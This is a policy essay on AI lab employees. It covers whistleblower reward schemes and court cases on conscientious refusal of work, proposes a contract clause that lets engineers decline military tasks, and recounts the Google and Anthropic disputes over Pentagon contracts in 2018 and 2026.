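An AI whistleblower office could instead pay fixed amounts from a public fund, perhaps financed by a levy on the labs. A panel of experts would decide how serious the danger was and pay more for earlier reports, whether or not the company had broken a rule. Ten $2 million awards a year would cost $20 million, which frontier labs could easily afford. The panel would have the difficult job of judging harm that hadn't happened yet, and the company would usually argue that it never would have. Awards based on fines are easier to set because a court or regulator has already settled the amount of the fine.

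Neither approach helps an employee who objects to a lawful military contract, and probably neither should, because the government she would report to is the customer and already knows about the contract.

### False reports

The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents business, has long worried that large rewards attract bad claims. *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (Hutt and Dolinsky, 2011), a paper for its legal reform institute, suggested capping awards and giving employees an incentive to use internal compliance programmes first. The Chamber has an obvious interest in fewer lawsuits, but the concern is reasonable. Heese and colleagues found that only half of the whistleblowers had reported the problem internally before contacting the authorities.

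Higher rewards don't seem to discourage internal reporting or encourage weak lawsuits. Dey and colleagues found no drop in internal reporting after the appeals court decisions, and Dyck and colleagues found that weak lawsuits made up a smaller share of cases in healthcare, where rewards were available, than in other industries. An AI office could also pay a higher percentage to people who told the company first, with an exception for those whose bosses were responsible for the misconduct.

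The work of sorting good tips from bad ones is a more serious difficulty. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 people. Many of those awards were probably for tips from earlier years, so the two numbers don't give a success rate. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 employees sift the SEC's tips, which would mean roughly 500 to 830 tips each that year.

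Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little harm as long as they fail. If so many succeed that companies expect a fine whether or not they obey the rules, companies have no reason to obey them. This is true, but an investigation lasting months can also harm an innocent company. An AI office would probably get far fewer tips than the SEC, but each could take longer to check. An investigator can often test an allegation of fraud against invoices and bank records. To check a claim that a model is dangerous, the office might need access to the model and experts whom the labs would pay far more.

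Another worry is that offering money will deter people who act on principle. Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence as conflicting, but a literature review they cite found that rewards increase reporting overall. Anyone insulted by the money could decline it.

### Leaks and distrust

A tip about a frontier model may contain trade secrets or instructions that would help someone build a weapon. An office that collected such tips from every lab would be an attractive target for foreign spies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that whistleblower programmes should be narrow in scope and keep reports out of public view. The office could ask people to describe a problem without attaching the evidence, then send an inspector to look at it inside the lab.

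Such an office might also reduce leaks, since employees with no safe place to report may turn to the press. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes Christopher Wylie as one of the few technology whistleblowers who risked liability for breaking a nondisclosure agreement. He told journalists how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. An employee who could safely report to an official would have less need to take that risk.

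Rewards could also make colleagues suspicious of each other. Researchers find faults in a model by talking frankly about them, and they may talk less if anyone in the room could earn $12 million from what they say. Disapproval from other people is already a powerful deterrent, which 47% to 77% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers had to overcome. A reward might increase that disapproval, because colleagues could accuse the whistleblower of acting for the money.

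This distrust is useful when a company is hiding something. Baker and colleagues note that how well a whistleblower programme works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A manager who needs twenty people to keep quiet about a faked test has to worry about all twenty, and a large reward gives each of them another reason to talk. An honest lab has less to fear if the office pays only for reports of serious violations or dangers, and never for an ordinary bug that the team is already fixing. It is unknown whether researchers would trust that distinction. Dey and colleagues measured lawsuits, incomes and divorces, but not whether people at the accused companies stopped confiding in each other.

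## Researchers and clinicians who refused work on moral grounds

Employees usually have to keep doing their assigned work after they report a danger, or when they think a lawful project is wrong. Drug researchers, midwives and a tram driver have gone to court over whether they could refuse work they objected to and keep their jobs. The judges had to settle questions that the demands of DeepMind's staff leave open, such as what counts as a moral objection and how closely someone must be involved in a project before she may refuse.

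### Saccharin in a children's medicine

In 1975 Grace Pierce was the only medical doctor on an Ortho Pharmaceutical team developing loperamide, a liquid diarrhoea drug for infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, a sweetener that some scientists suspected of causing cancer. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have taken about three months to develop. Everyone except Pierce then decided to go ahead, apparently on instructions from the marketing division. She told her supervisor that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. He took her off the project and asked her to choose another. Her salary would have stayed the same, but she felt the company was demoting her, so she resigned and sued.

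Pierce lost her case, *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), in the Supreme Court of New Jersey, although the majority assumed in her favour that the company had ended her employment over the drug. The court also created an exception to at-will employment, under which an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate "a clear mandate of public policy". Such a mandate can come from statutes, regulations, court decisions and sometimes a profession's code of ethics. The employee has to identify a specific mandate, and personal morals do not count as one.

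Pierce could not identify one. She had testified that she didn't know whether saccharin was unsafe, only that it was controversial. Ortho could not test the drug on patients without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so her work put nobody at risk. The majority thought the oath's promise never to do harm was too general to forbid laboratory research. It said the case would have been "far different" if the FDA had refused permission and Ortho had insisted on testing the drug on people anyway.

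The majority also predicted "chaos" if one doctor's conscience could determine whether research continued. This seems overstated. Ortho had already taken Pierce off the project and could have continued without her, so a right to decline the work would not have let her stop it.

In dissent, Justice Pashman accepted the new rule but thought Pierce should have had a trial. He listed several detailed codes on medical experiments, including the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, and argued that any of them could supply the public policy mandate the rule required. The majority answered that Pierce had not relied on them. An objector should therefore cite the most specific rule she can find, and do so early.

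An AI researcher would be worse off than Pierce in one way, because AI research isn't a licensed profession with codes like those Pashman cited. But the court relied heavily on the FDA as an outside check, and no American regulator must approve a frontier model before release. A judge following the same reasoning would have less reason to tell an AI researcher that someone else would catch the problem.

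New Jersey later passed the Conscientious Employee Protection Act, which, as quoted by FindLaw, protects an employee who "refuses to participate" in an activity that she reasonably believes is incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety, welfare or the environment. A reasonable belief is easier to establish than an actual conflict, but she must still identify such a mandate. The state's highest court has also rejected a company's argument that the Act doesn't cover "watchdog employees" who are only doing their ordinary jobs. WHYY's *'Watchdog employees' protected under NJ whistleblower law, high court rules* reports that the plaintiff, a clinical trials director, said his employer fired him because he wanted to recall surgical products. Safety testers at an AI lab would need the same protection, because raising objections is part of their job.

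Most American frontier lab staff work in California, where the state Supreme Court recognised a similar claim in 1980 for a man who refused to help fix retail prices. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code also forbids employers to punish anyone for refusing to take part in breaking a statute. Under these rules, the hypothetical engineer whose lab skipped a promised cyberattack test could probably refuse to help colleagues get access to the model, because SB 53 makes the promise binding. Neither rule would protect her if she refused work on a lawful military contract.

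### A nausea drug and nuclear war

German law gives much more weight to the objector's conscience. The constitution protects freedom of conscience, and an employer's instructions must be fair. The leading case for researchers is the Federal Labour Court's decision of 24 May 1989 (2 AZR 285/88).

Doctors at the German subsidiary of Beecham, a British drug company, refused to work on a drug to suppress nausea and vomiting. The company said the drug was for cancer patients, whose treatment often makes them sick. But an internal document noted that the market would be much larger if the drug also worked against radiation sickness, including after a nuclear war. The doctors feared that such a drug would make nuclear war seem easier to fight, because soldiers exposed to radiation could keep fighting longer. The company dismissed them, and the lower courts sided with the company.

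The Federal Labour Court set aside the lower court's judgment. It held that an employer may not assign work that causes an avoidable conflict of conscience. Judges can check whether the conflict is real and serious, but not whether the employee's moral view is correct. They must then consider whether she should have expected such work when she took the job, whether the employer's operations require her to do it, and whether further conflicts are likely.

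A company can still dismiss an objector if it has no other suitable work for her, on the ground that she is unable to do the job rather than for misconduct. The Federal Labour Court sent the doctors' case back for the lower court to determine whether Beecham had other work for them.

This case resembles AI work more than Pierce's does, because the doctors objected to a possible second use of a mainly beneficial substance. It was apparently granisetron, which became a standard treatment for nausea in cancer patients. An engineer who refuses to improve a general-purpose model because an army might use it is in a similar position, although the army may already be a customer.

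In *Kündigung wegen Glaubenskonflikts* (2011), the same court applied this approach to a Muslim supermarket worker who refused to handle alcoholic drinks. It held that an employer can misuse its discretion by insisting on such work despite a serious conflict of faith. Even so, Witschen was surprised by how rarely German courts applied freedom of conscience outside cases about military service (*Restriktive Auslegungen des Rechts auf Gewissensfreiheit*).

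A recent case shows how an objector can prove a genuine conflict and still lose. A tram driver, whom the state had recognised as a conscientious objector in 1993, refused to drive a tram painted in army camouflage with a recruitment slogan. In ArbG München's *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"* (2026), the city's labour court accepted that driving it troubled his conscience, partly because he had asked management for a solution before he was ever assigned to it. But the court ruled that he had to drive it, for three main reasons:

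- Driving an advertisement for the army was far from the core of his objection, which was to bearing arms.
- The employer could easily have made an exception for him alone. But it would then have had to treat its other employees equally, about 5,000 people who might object to all sorts of advertisements.
- He had been assigned to the tram only once in 21 months.

The last reason can also support the driver, since an employer that rarely needs someone for a task will rarely suffer much from excusing him. ArbG München replied that the employer would have to check the roster practically every day, though scheduling software could presumably do this. The driver's appeal is pending.

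An engineer at an AI lab who adapted models for an army every day could not lose her case for this reason. Someone who trained a general-purpose model might well lose for the first reason, because a German court could treat her work as remote from any actual use of force.

### What "participation" means in medicine

Medicine has the longest experience with a written right to refuse. Under section 4 of Britain's Abortion Act 1967, nobody has a duty to "participate in any treatment authorised by this Act" to which they have a conscientious objection. If anyone disputes the objection, the objector has to prove it. Objectors must still help when treatment is necessary to save a woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury.

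The courts have read "participate" narrowly. In 1988 the House of Lords ruled that a doctor's secretary could not use the clause to refuse to type a letter referring a patient for an abortion. The UK Supreme Court went further in *Greater Glasgow Health Board v Doogan* (2014). Mary Doogan and Concepta Wood were Catholic midwives who coordinated a labour ward in Glasgow. They did not have to carry out abortions themselves, but they objected to assigning, supervising and supporting the midwives who did. A Scottish appeal court agreed with them, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision.

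Lady Hale, who wrote the judgment, held that participating means taking part in the treatment in a "hands-on" way. This includes giving the drugs that induce labour and caring for the woman during it, but not managing the ward's staff or answering telephone calls to book patients in. She thought it unlikely that Parliament had in mind the many administrative and managerial tasks of a hospital. She also said that an objector has to refer the patient to a colleague who doesn't share the objection.

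This reading is practical because a ward needs a coordinator at all hours, and one who could opt out of every task connected to a procedure they objected to would be hard to work with. But it can treat responsibility unfairly. A junior colleague who follows instructions can refuse to take part, while the person who organises the procedure cannot, even though the organiser may contribute more to it.

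Objectors sometimes define participation in war very broadly. When conscientious objectors in German hospitals held a warning strike during the Gulf War, they said they were protesting against having to take part in anything that supports making war. Some workers said they would not treat evacuated American wounded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Objectors in Germany Pose Medical Issue* (1991). Few employers could accept a rule that let a nurse refuse to treat a wounded soldier because his recovery might help an army.

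American law covers more activities than Doogan. The Church Amendments, federal laws first passed in 1973, protect health staff who refuse to "perform or assist in" sterilisations or abortions at institutions with certain federal funding. One provision also bars institutions that receive federal health funds for biomedical or behavioural research from punishing health staff who refuse any lawful research activity that violates their religious beliefs or moral convictions. Some American researchers therefore already have a right to refuse lawful work on purely moral grounds, but it is hard to use because federal courts have generally held that individuals can't sue under these laws and have to rely on the government to enforce them. The right also wouldn't apply to ordinary work at an AI company.

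### When most of the doctors refuse

Italy's abortion law of 1978 also lets medical staff object. According to the health ministry, about 63% of gynaecologists and about 40% of anaesthetists were registered objectors in 2021. In some southern regions, more than 80% of gynaecologists objected. The law still requires hospitals to provide abortions, so a small number of doctors may have to perform all of them.

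Ministry reports have argued that this is manageable on average, because the remaining gynaecologists each perform only about one abortion a week. But a national average doesn't help a patient whose nearest hospital has no willing doctor. *The impact of gynecologists' conscientious objection on abortion access* (Autorino, Mattioli and Mencarini, 2020) found that women in regions with more objectors waited longer and more often travelled to another region. This is a correlation, and the regions differ in other ways, but it is what one would expect when willing staff are scarce.

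In 2016 the European Committee of Social Rights, which monitors a treaty on social and economic rights, upheld a complaint by an Italian trade union. It found that doctors who did not object to performing abortions suffered disadvantages at work and that Italy had not done enough to protect them from harassment. Some doctors may register as objectors because abortion work is repetitive and bad for their careers, which would make the official figures a poor measure of how many refuse on moral grounds.

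One hospital in Rome responded in 2017 by advertising posts specifically for gynaecologists who would perform abortions. An AI lab could do the same for military projects, so the people it hired would know from the start what they would be doing. This would answer the German courts' question about what an employee should have expected. It would also give objectors less power, because the lab would need them less.

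### Dangerous work and protected beliefs

The right to leave dangerous work mainly protects the worker's own body, although people often compare it with a right of conscientious refusal. Under American safety rules, an employee may refuse a task if she reasonably fears death or serious injury, has no reasonable alternative, and has too little time to get the danger corrected through normal channels. An engineer who is safe at work can't invoke this rule on the grounds that her software might kill someone abroad.

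British law is slightly wider. An employee may leave if she reasonably believes there is a serious and imminent danger that she can't avert. She may also take appropriate steps to protect "other persons". In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a case about a chef who refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, an appeal tribunal held that these words include the public. An engineer who refused to switch on a model that was about to control dangerous machinery might try this argument. Someone working on a model that an army might misuse next year would find the argument much harder to make, because that danger isn't imminent.

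Discrimination law may help more. American employers have to accommodate religious practices unless this would cause undue hardship. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Groff v. DeJoy*, undue hardship has meant a substantial burden in relation to the employer's business. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also treats moral beliefs as religious if someone holds them with the strength of traditional religious views. A Quaker at a large AI company could therefore have a good claim to stay off a weapons project if the company could easily move her. A colleague who thinks the same project is bad foreign policy probably has no claim, because political opinions don't qualify.

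In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs as well as religion, and pacifism probably qualifies. The Act doesn't create a general duty to accommodate beliefs, and an employer can defend a rule that disadvantages pacifists if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Objections to one army or one contract may look more like opinions than protected beliefs. This could be a problem for many of the DeepMind objectors, who oppose particular military uses of AI and may not be pacifists.

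### Microsoft's offer to objectors

In October 2018 Microsoft was competing for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, and some of its staff had publicly asked it to withdraw. Its president, Brad Smith, replied in a blog post that the company would continue to supply the US military. He added that Microsoft supported "talent mobility" for employees who wanted to work on a different project or team, for whatever reason.

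The offer was sensible but limited. An employee didn't have to justify her objection, and a company of Microsoft's size had plenty of other work. But Smith promised only to support a move, so the employee would presumably still have to find a team that wanted her. He also said nothing about her grade or bonus. Pierce's case shows why such terms matter, since she too could have chosen other projects but left because she felt the move was a demotion. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published how many people moved because of the offer.

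A few months later Microsoft employees protested against a contract to supply the army with headsets based on the HoloLens, which projects images over what the wearer sees. They pointed out that many engineers had worked on the device before the contract existed, believing it would help people such as architects. Moving to another team would not have helped these engineers because they had already done the work. The employees also complained that Microsoft didn't tell its engineers enough about how customers would use their work. Anyone who trains a general-purpose AI model could make the same two complaints.

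### What engineers feel able to do

Many engineers might not use a formal right to refuse work even if they had one. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software workers and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns at work. The concerns included military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance, and ranged from a single bug to whether an industry should exist.

Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns. Company incentives worked against them, and some felt too insecure to press the point, for example because they needed the income or a visa. Widder and colleagues conclude that employees need help building collective power as well as recognising ethical problems. Their participants were not a random sample, so we can't infer how common these experiences are. Still, the study suggests that a right to refuse work written for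 a confident senior researcher may do little for a junior one on a work visa.

The engineers in that study saw product managers as the people they had to convince. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) studied product managers through 25 interviews and a survey of 303 people. The managers tended to see themselves as upholding standards set by senior leaders rather than making independent ethical decisions. They could review their team's work or protect private data without much support, but needed the organisation's backing to delay a product. Some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely where leaders were committed or the organisation had AI principles.

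These answers are self-reports, and most came from people who use generative AI in their work rather than build frontier models. But the two studies suggest that an engineer may take an objection to a manager who doesn't believe he has the authority to act on it. A right to refuse should therefore come with a requirement that someone senior respond. New Jersey law gives employees another reason to complain to senior management. For some dismissal claims, the state courts' model jury instructions treat a direct complaint to senior management as ordinarily sufficient, but generally not a complaint to an immediate supervisor.

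### Five people who work on the same model

Suppose a lab sells its general-purpose model to an army, whose analysts will use it on a classified network to summarise drone footage. A narrow rule based on Doogan would let employees refuse only hands-on work for the army. A broad rule would let them refuse any work that might enable the use they object to.

| Role | Usual task | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
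|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | Improves the model for all customers | May not refuse | May refuse almost the whole job |
| Safety tester | Checks whether the model helps with dangerous requests | May refuse only tests done for the army | May refuse any test needed for release |
| Fine-tuning engineer | Trains a special version on drone footage | May refuse | May refuse |
| Infrastructure engineer | Keeps the model running on the lab's and customers' computers | May refuse only work on the army's system | May refuse work on shared systems too |
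| Deployment engineer | Helps the analysts use the model | May refuse | May refuse |

The narrow rule works well for the fine-tuning and deployment engineers, but it gives the training engineer no right to refuse, even though the army is mainly buying what she built. The broad rule covers her contribution, but she could hardly use it and still do her job. It could also make the model more dangerous, because the lab can still sell a faulty model if a safety tester refuses to look for faults.

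A rule between the two could cover any task the lab would not have assigned without the contract. It would cover the fine-tuning and deployment engineers, and the others whenever they did something specially for the army. Unlike Doogan, it would also cover a manager who ran the army project. That seems fair, since a lab can usually find another manager more easily than a hospital can find another ward coordinator at night.

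A lab might try to evade this rule by presenting military work as a general improvement. If the army wants a model that is better at recognising vehicles from above, managers could tell the training team that farmers and insurers want the same thing. Someone would need to check the planning documents to see whether the lab had planned the work before the army asked for it.

This rule does not cover a training engineer who does only general work. She could ask to transfer to research with little military value, but no individual right can give her control over who uses a model she helped train. For that, she needs a body that reviews contracts, or enough colleagues who agree with her.

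### A workable clause

A lab could put the following terms in its employment contracts, or agree them with a union if the two sides choose to bargain over them:

1. An employee may decline any task that the lab would not have assigned without a contract with armed forces, intelligence agencies or police. The lab may add other subjects to the list.

2. The lab must tell employees which such customer a task is for before they begin. If that is secret, it must at least tell them that the task is on the list.

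3. The employee writes to a named senior person outside her own chain of management. She identifies the task and explains briefly why she can't do it in good conscience. She doesn't have to show that her view is right.

4. She stops the task within five working days, after handing it over. She must still help with an emergency that puts someone's life at risk, such as a fault that makes the model misidentify people.

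5. The lab gives her comparable work at the same grade and salary. Her shares continue to vest, and for the next year her bonus can't fall below the average of her last two.

6. If the lab finds no comparable work within six months, it may end her employment with a year's pay. She also keeps the shares that would have vested in that year.

7. A panel with one member chosen by staff, one by management and a neutral chair settles disputes within ten working days. She doesn't have to do the task while she waits.

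8. The lab protects employees who accept the work from harassment, and publishes the number of refusals each year without names.

The sixth term will disappoint some supporters, but without it a small lab with one main customer might have to pay someone indefinitely for doing nothing. German law permits dismissal in the same situation, and a year's pay gives the lab a good reason to look hard for other work for that person before dismissing them.

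The second term would be hard to apply to classified projects, where even the customer's name may be secret. Telling employees only that a task is on the list would reveal little, and those who object to all such work could still refuse. But an employee who objects to working for one particular army would have to guess whether it was the customer.

### Burdens, false claims and replacements

An objector's colleagues may have to do her share of unpopular work. Suppose ten engineers take week-long turns on call for the army's system. If three refuse, the other seven are on call every seventh week instead of every tenth, or 43% more often. The lab could hire replacements or pay more for these shifts, and it should do so quickly, because colleagues could otherwise resent the objectors. Italy's experience suggests that leaving the work to a willing minority is a bad policy. If a whole team refuses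 at once, the lab should have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to hand the work over to others before the team stops. This would inconvenience a military customer, but the lab could make it less likely by recruiting people specifically for the project.

Some employees might invent a moral objection to avoid boring work or an unpleasant manager. The German approach is a reasonable safeguard. The employee must describe a concrete and serious conflict and say exactly which tasks it affects, but nobody judges whether her morals are sound. Evidence of earlier conduct helps, as it did for the tram driver. A lab can also discourage false claims by choosing the objector's next project itself, as long as the work is comparable. A few dishonest people would still succeed, but they would gain only a change of tasks, which many companies allow anyway. A strict inquiry into everyone's beliefs would therefore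 probably do more harm than the false claims.

The more serious objection is that refusal may change nothing outside the objector's own life. The philosopher Bernard Williams described such a case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a chemist, badly needs work and could get a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. He opposes this research, but if he declines the job, it will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously. Williams argued that a theory which simply tells George to take the job neglects his integrity, because each of us has a special responsibility for what we ourselves do.

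This is a good reason to let people refuse, but it isn't evidence that refusal makes AI safer. Refusal could make AI less safe if the engineers most troubled by a military project leave it, because those who remain may be less likely to notice a danger or report one. The lab also avoids the publicity of a resignation. A manager could welcome a right-to-refuse clause as an easy way to remove critics from a team.

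Refusal has a larger effect when replacements are scarce, as in Italy. Few people have trained frontier models, so losing two of them could delay a project by months, while a lab could probably replace an engineer who does routine installation much sooner. But the specialists who are hardest to replace often do general work, which the clause above would not let them refuse.

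## Google staff and Pentagon contracts in 2018 and 2026

An engineer who refuses a task alone rarely stops a project. Google's staff have twice tried to stop AI work for the Pentagon by objecting in large numbers. In 2018 Google gave up the contract they opposed, but in April 2026 it signed a much broader one. Anthropic's management had refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, so we can also compare the effects of a company's refusal with those of employees' objections.

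### Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began by using AI to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage, so that analysts didn't have to watch all of it. The press revealed Google's involvement in March 2018. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) says 3,000 employees signed an open letter against the contract in April. *Google DeepMind workers vote to unionise after classified Pentagon AI deal* (Stan, 2026) gives the number as 4,000, probably because people kept signing. About a dozen employees resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violates international norms.

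Google conceded less than many people remember. It let the contract run out rather than cancelling it, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the company would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In October it also dropped out of the bidding for the $10 billion cloud contract that Microsoft was pursuing. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications, so the withdrawal can't be credited entirely to its staff.

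A much smaller group may have been just as effective. Bloomberg reported that year that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", which isolates a customer's system from outside networks. Managers postponed the feature, which Google needed to win sensitive military work.

Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data company that works closely with armed forces and intelligence agencies, became its best-known contractor, and the Pentagon has since raised the ceiling of its main Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* describes Palantir's Maven Smart System as AI that helps military personnel identify potential targets and process intelligence faster. The protest kept Google out of this work for several years and may have delayed the programme.

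### Scarce talent and a shared culture

According to Belfield, campaigns like the one against Maven succeeded mainly because AI specialists were scarce and had a strong shared culture.

Google's researchers had bargaining power because they were scarce. In the definition he uses, bargaining power depends on how much each side can hurt the other by failing to agree, and how well it can bear its own losses. Google could not easily replace its researchers or carry on without them. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply. Google also sold mainly to consumers, so bad publicity hurt it more than it would hurt a company like Palantir.

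The shared culture made it easier for researchers to act together. They attended the same few conferences and had debated autonomous weapons for years. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter on such weapons since 2015. In April 2018, the same month as the Maven letter, 50 researchers boycotted a South Korean university over its links with an arms company, and the university soon clarified that it would not work on autonomous weapons. Belfield also cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

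He doubted that either advantage would last. Universities were training many more specialists, and companies might need less-skilled staff as they moved from research to installing finished products. A larger community, whose members hadn't all met at the same small conferences, might also agree on less.

His explanation did not fit every case even in 2018. Microsoft's employees had similar skills and belonged to the same community, but their company kept seeking military contracts over their objections. Staff at Amazon and Salesforce protested against contracts with border and immigration agencies, also without clear success. One likely difference is that Google had less money at stake. According to Stan, Maven was worth only a few million dollars to Google, which made most of its money from advertising. Microsoft would have had to give up a chance at $10 billion to satisfy its employees.

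### Nimbus and the end of the weapons pledge

Google's next big dispute was over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract shared with Amazon to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Google has said Nimbus is not intended for sensitive weapons or intelligence work. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers use Nimbus.

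In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices in the United States, and the company fired 28 people, by Stan's count. Google said those fired had disrupted their colleagues' work, so the dismissals don't show that it would fire someone for signing a letter, though they probably made other employees more cautious. The dismissals also drew attention to the Nimbus contract. Sofia Liguori of DeepMind says she first heard of it because of them.

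The following month nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter asking it to end its contracts with military organisations. They argued that such contracts broke Google's AI principles. They also asked for a new governance body and a review of how military clients used the lab's technology. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reports that Google took no decisive action.

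Staff lost that argument in February 2025, when Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance work from its principles. Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, including on national security. This is a respectable reason for the change, but it left staff without a promise they could hold Google to. Anthropic's staff later lost the pause pledge in the same way.

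In 2018, when staff were protesting against a censored search engine for China, two anonymous employees wrote that relying on individuals to organise against each new project was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". The 2024 request for a governance body and the ethics board that DeepMind's union campaigners want are both attempts to end that reliance.

### The classified agreement of April 2026

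On 27 April 2026, more than 560 Google employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. The first report that Google had signed an agreement for such work came hours later, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Signatures rose to about 600, including those of some 20 directors and vice presidents. More than 100 DeepMind employees signed a separate letter demanding that Google keep their research and models out of weapons development and autonomous targeting.

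The timing of the 2026 letter alone made it unlikely to succeed, because staff published it when the negotiations must have been almost over. In 2018 they had weeks to organise before Google had to decide whether to renew its contract. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, says he had warned senior managers earlier, but that they insisted Google wouldn't sign and largely ignored him.

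The contract is not public. The reported terms come from the news site The Information, which relied on a person familiar with the matter, and from later coverage:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", including classified work.
- The agreement restricts domestic mass surveillance, and also autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight and control.
- Google can't veto the government's uses of its AI.
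- Google must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* considers Google's terms similar to those OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted. But Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, so Google conceded more on at least that point.

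The restrictions look weak, and Turner called them "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The Pentagon's own policy already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, so a contract that requires "appropriate" oversight may add very little. Stan reports that the models will run on isolated networks, where Google can't see what users ask or what the models answer, so Google would probably not find out if the Pentagon broke the terms.

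Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies that support national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It told staff in a memo that it would continue such work. It has said it reviews every public-sector contract against its AI principles and acceptable-use rules. Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition for drone swarms after an internal ethics review, which is some evidence that these reviews have an effect. Stan reports that researchers found Google's position incoherent. Google may have a consistent policy of selling general-purpose tools but not building specific weapons, though that distinction matters less if the customer can use the general tool to develop the weapon.

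### The resignations of Turner, Liguori and Kirsch

Turner left in June. He wrote that Google had accepted weaker restrictions than OpenAI and that he couldn't stay in good conscience. Liguori and Andreas Kirsch resigned in October.

Liguori had worked at DeepMind since 2023 on routing power through electrical grids more efficiently, a job far removed from weapons. She objected to the company's work for the American and Israeli militaries and told the BBC that it made her "ashamed to work at Google". The day after the Pentagon agreement became public, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter she also argued that racing to deploy AI agents in today's world would be "a net evil". She was worried about decisions that people were already making, and stressed that she was not leaving over fears that AI might turn against humanity, which had prompted other resignations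 that autumn.

Kirsch's reasons were more technical. He told the BBC that current models are "not robust enough" for military and classified settings and that Google's oversight isn't adequate for such work, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. In NDTV's *'Ashamed To Work'*, he also says that Google seems to have no veto over how the Pentagon uses its AI and little knowledge of that use.

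Google could partly address Kirsch's concerns without giving up military customers, for instance by demanding more testing and the audit and suspension rights that an ethics board might insist on. This wouldn't satisfy Liguori, who thinks the company shouldn't help these armies at all. Google has announced no change to the agreement since they left, but it has promised not to enforce the clause that barred former staff from criticising the company. This suggests that their resignations affected how Google treats its employees more than they affected its contracts.

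### Anthropic's refusal and the joint letter

Anthropic was open to military work, and the Pentagon had used its Claude models since 2024. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

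Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, replied that the department had no interest in either. The two sides still disagreed over who would decide in a doubtful case. If the contract forbids mass surveillance, the supplier can object that a new programme amounts to it, whereas if the contract allows every lawful use, the government's lawyers settle the question.

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The label allows the Pentagon to remove a supplier from its systems and forbid contractors to use that supplier's products in their Pentagon work.

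At about this time, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked the leaders of both companies to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused, and warned that the Pentagon was trying to win over each company by making it fear that the other would give in. This was a sensible response to Maven, where the Pentagon found another supplier. But it would work only if managers at both companies held out, though either company could gain by signing first. A formal agreement between rivals to turn away a customer might also break antitrust law.

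OpenAI and xAI reached agreements with the Pentagon soon afterwards, and Google followed. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, leaving Anthropic the only one to refuse.

### Two courts on the "supply chain risk" label

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company provisionally in March and finally in August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the record the government used to justify its actions "slim". She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by making a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government.

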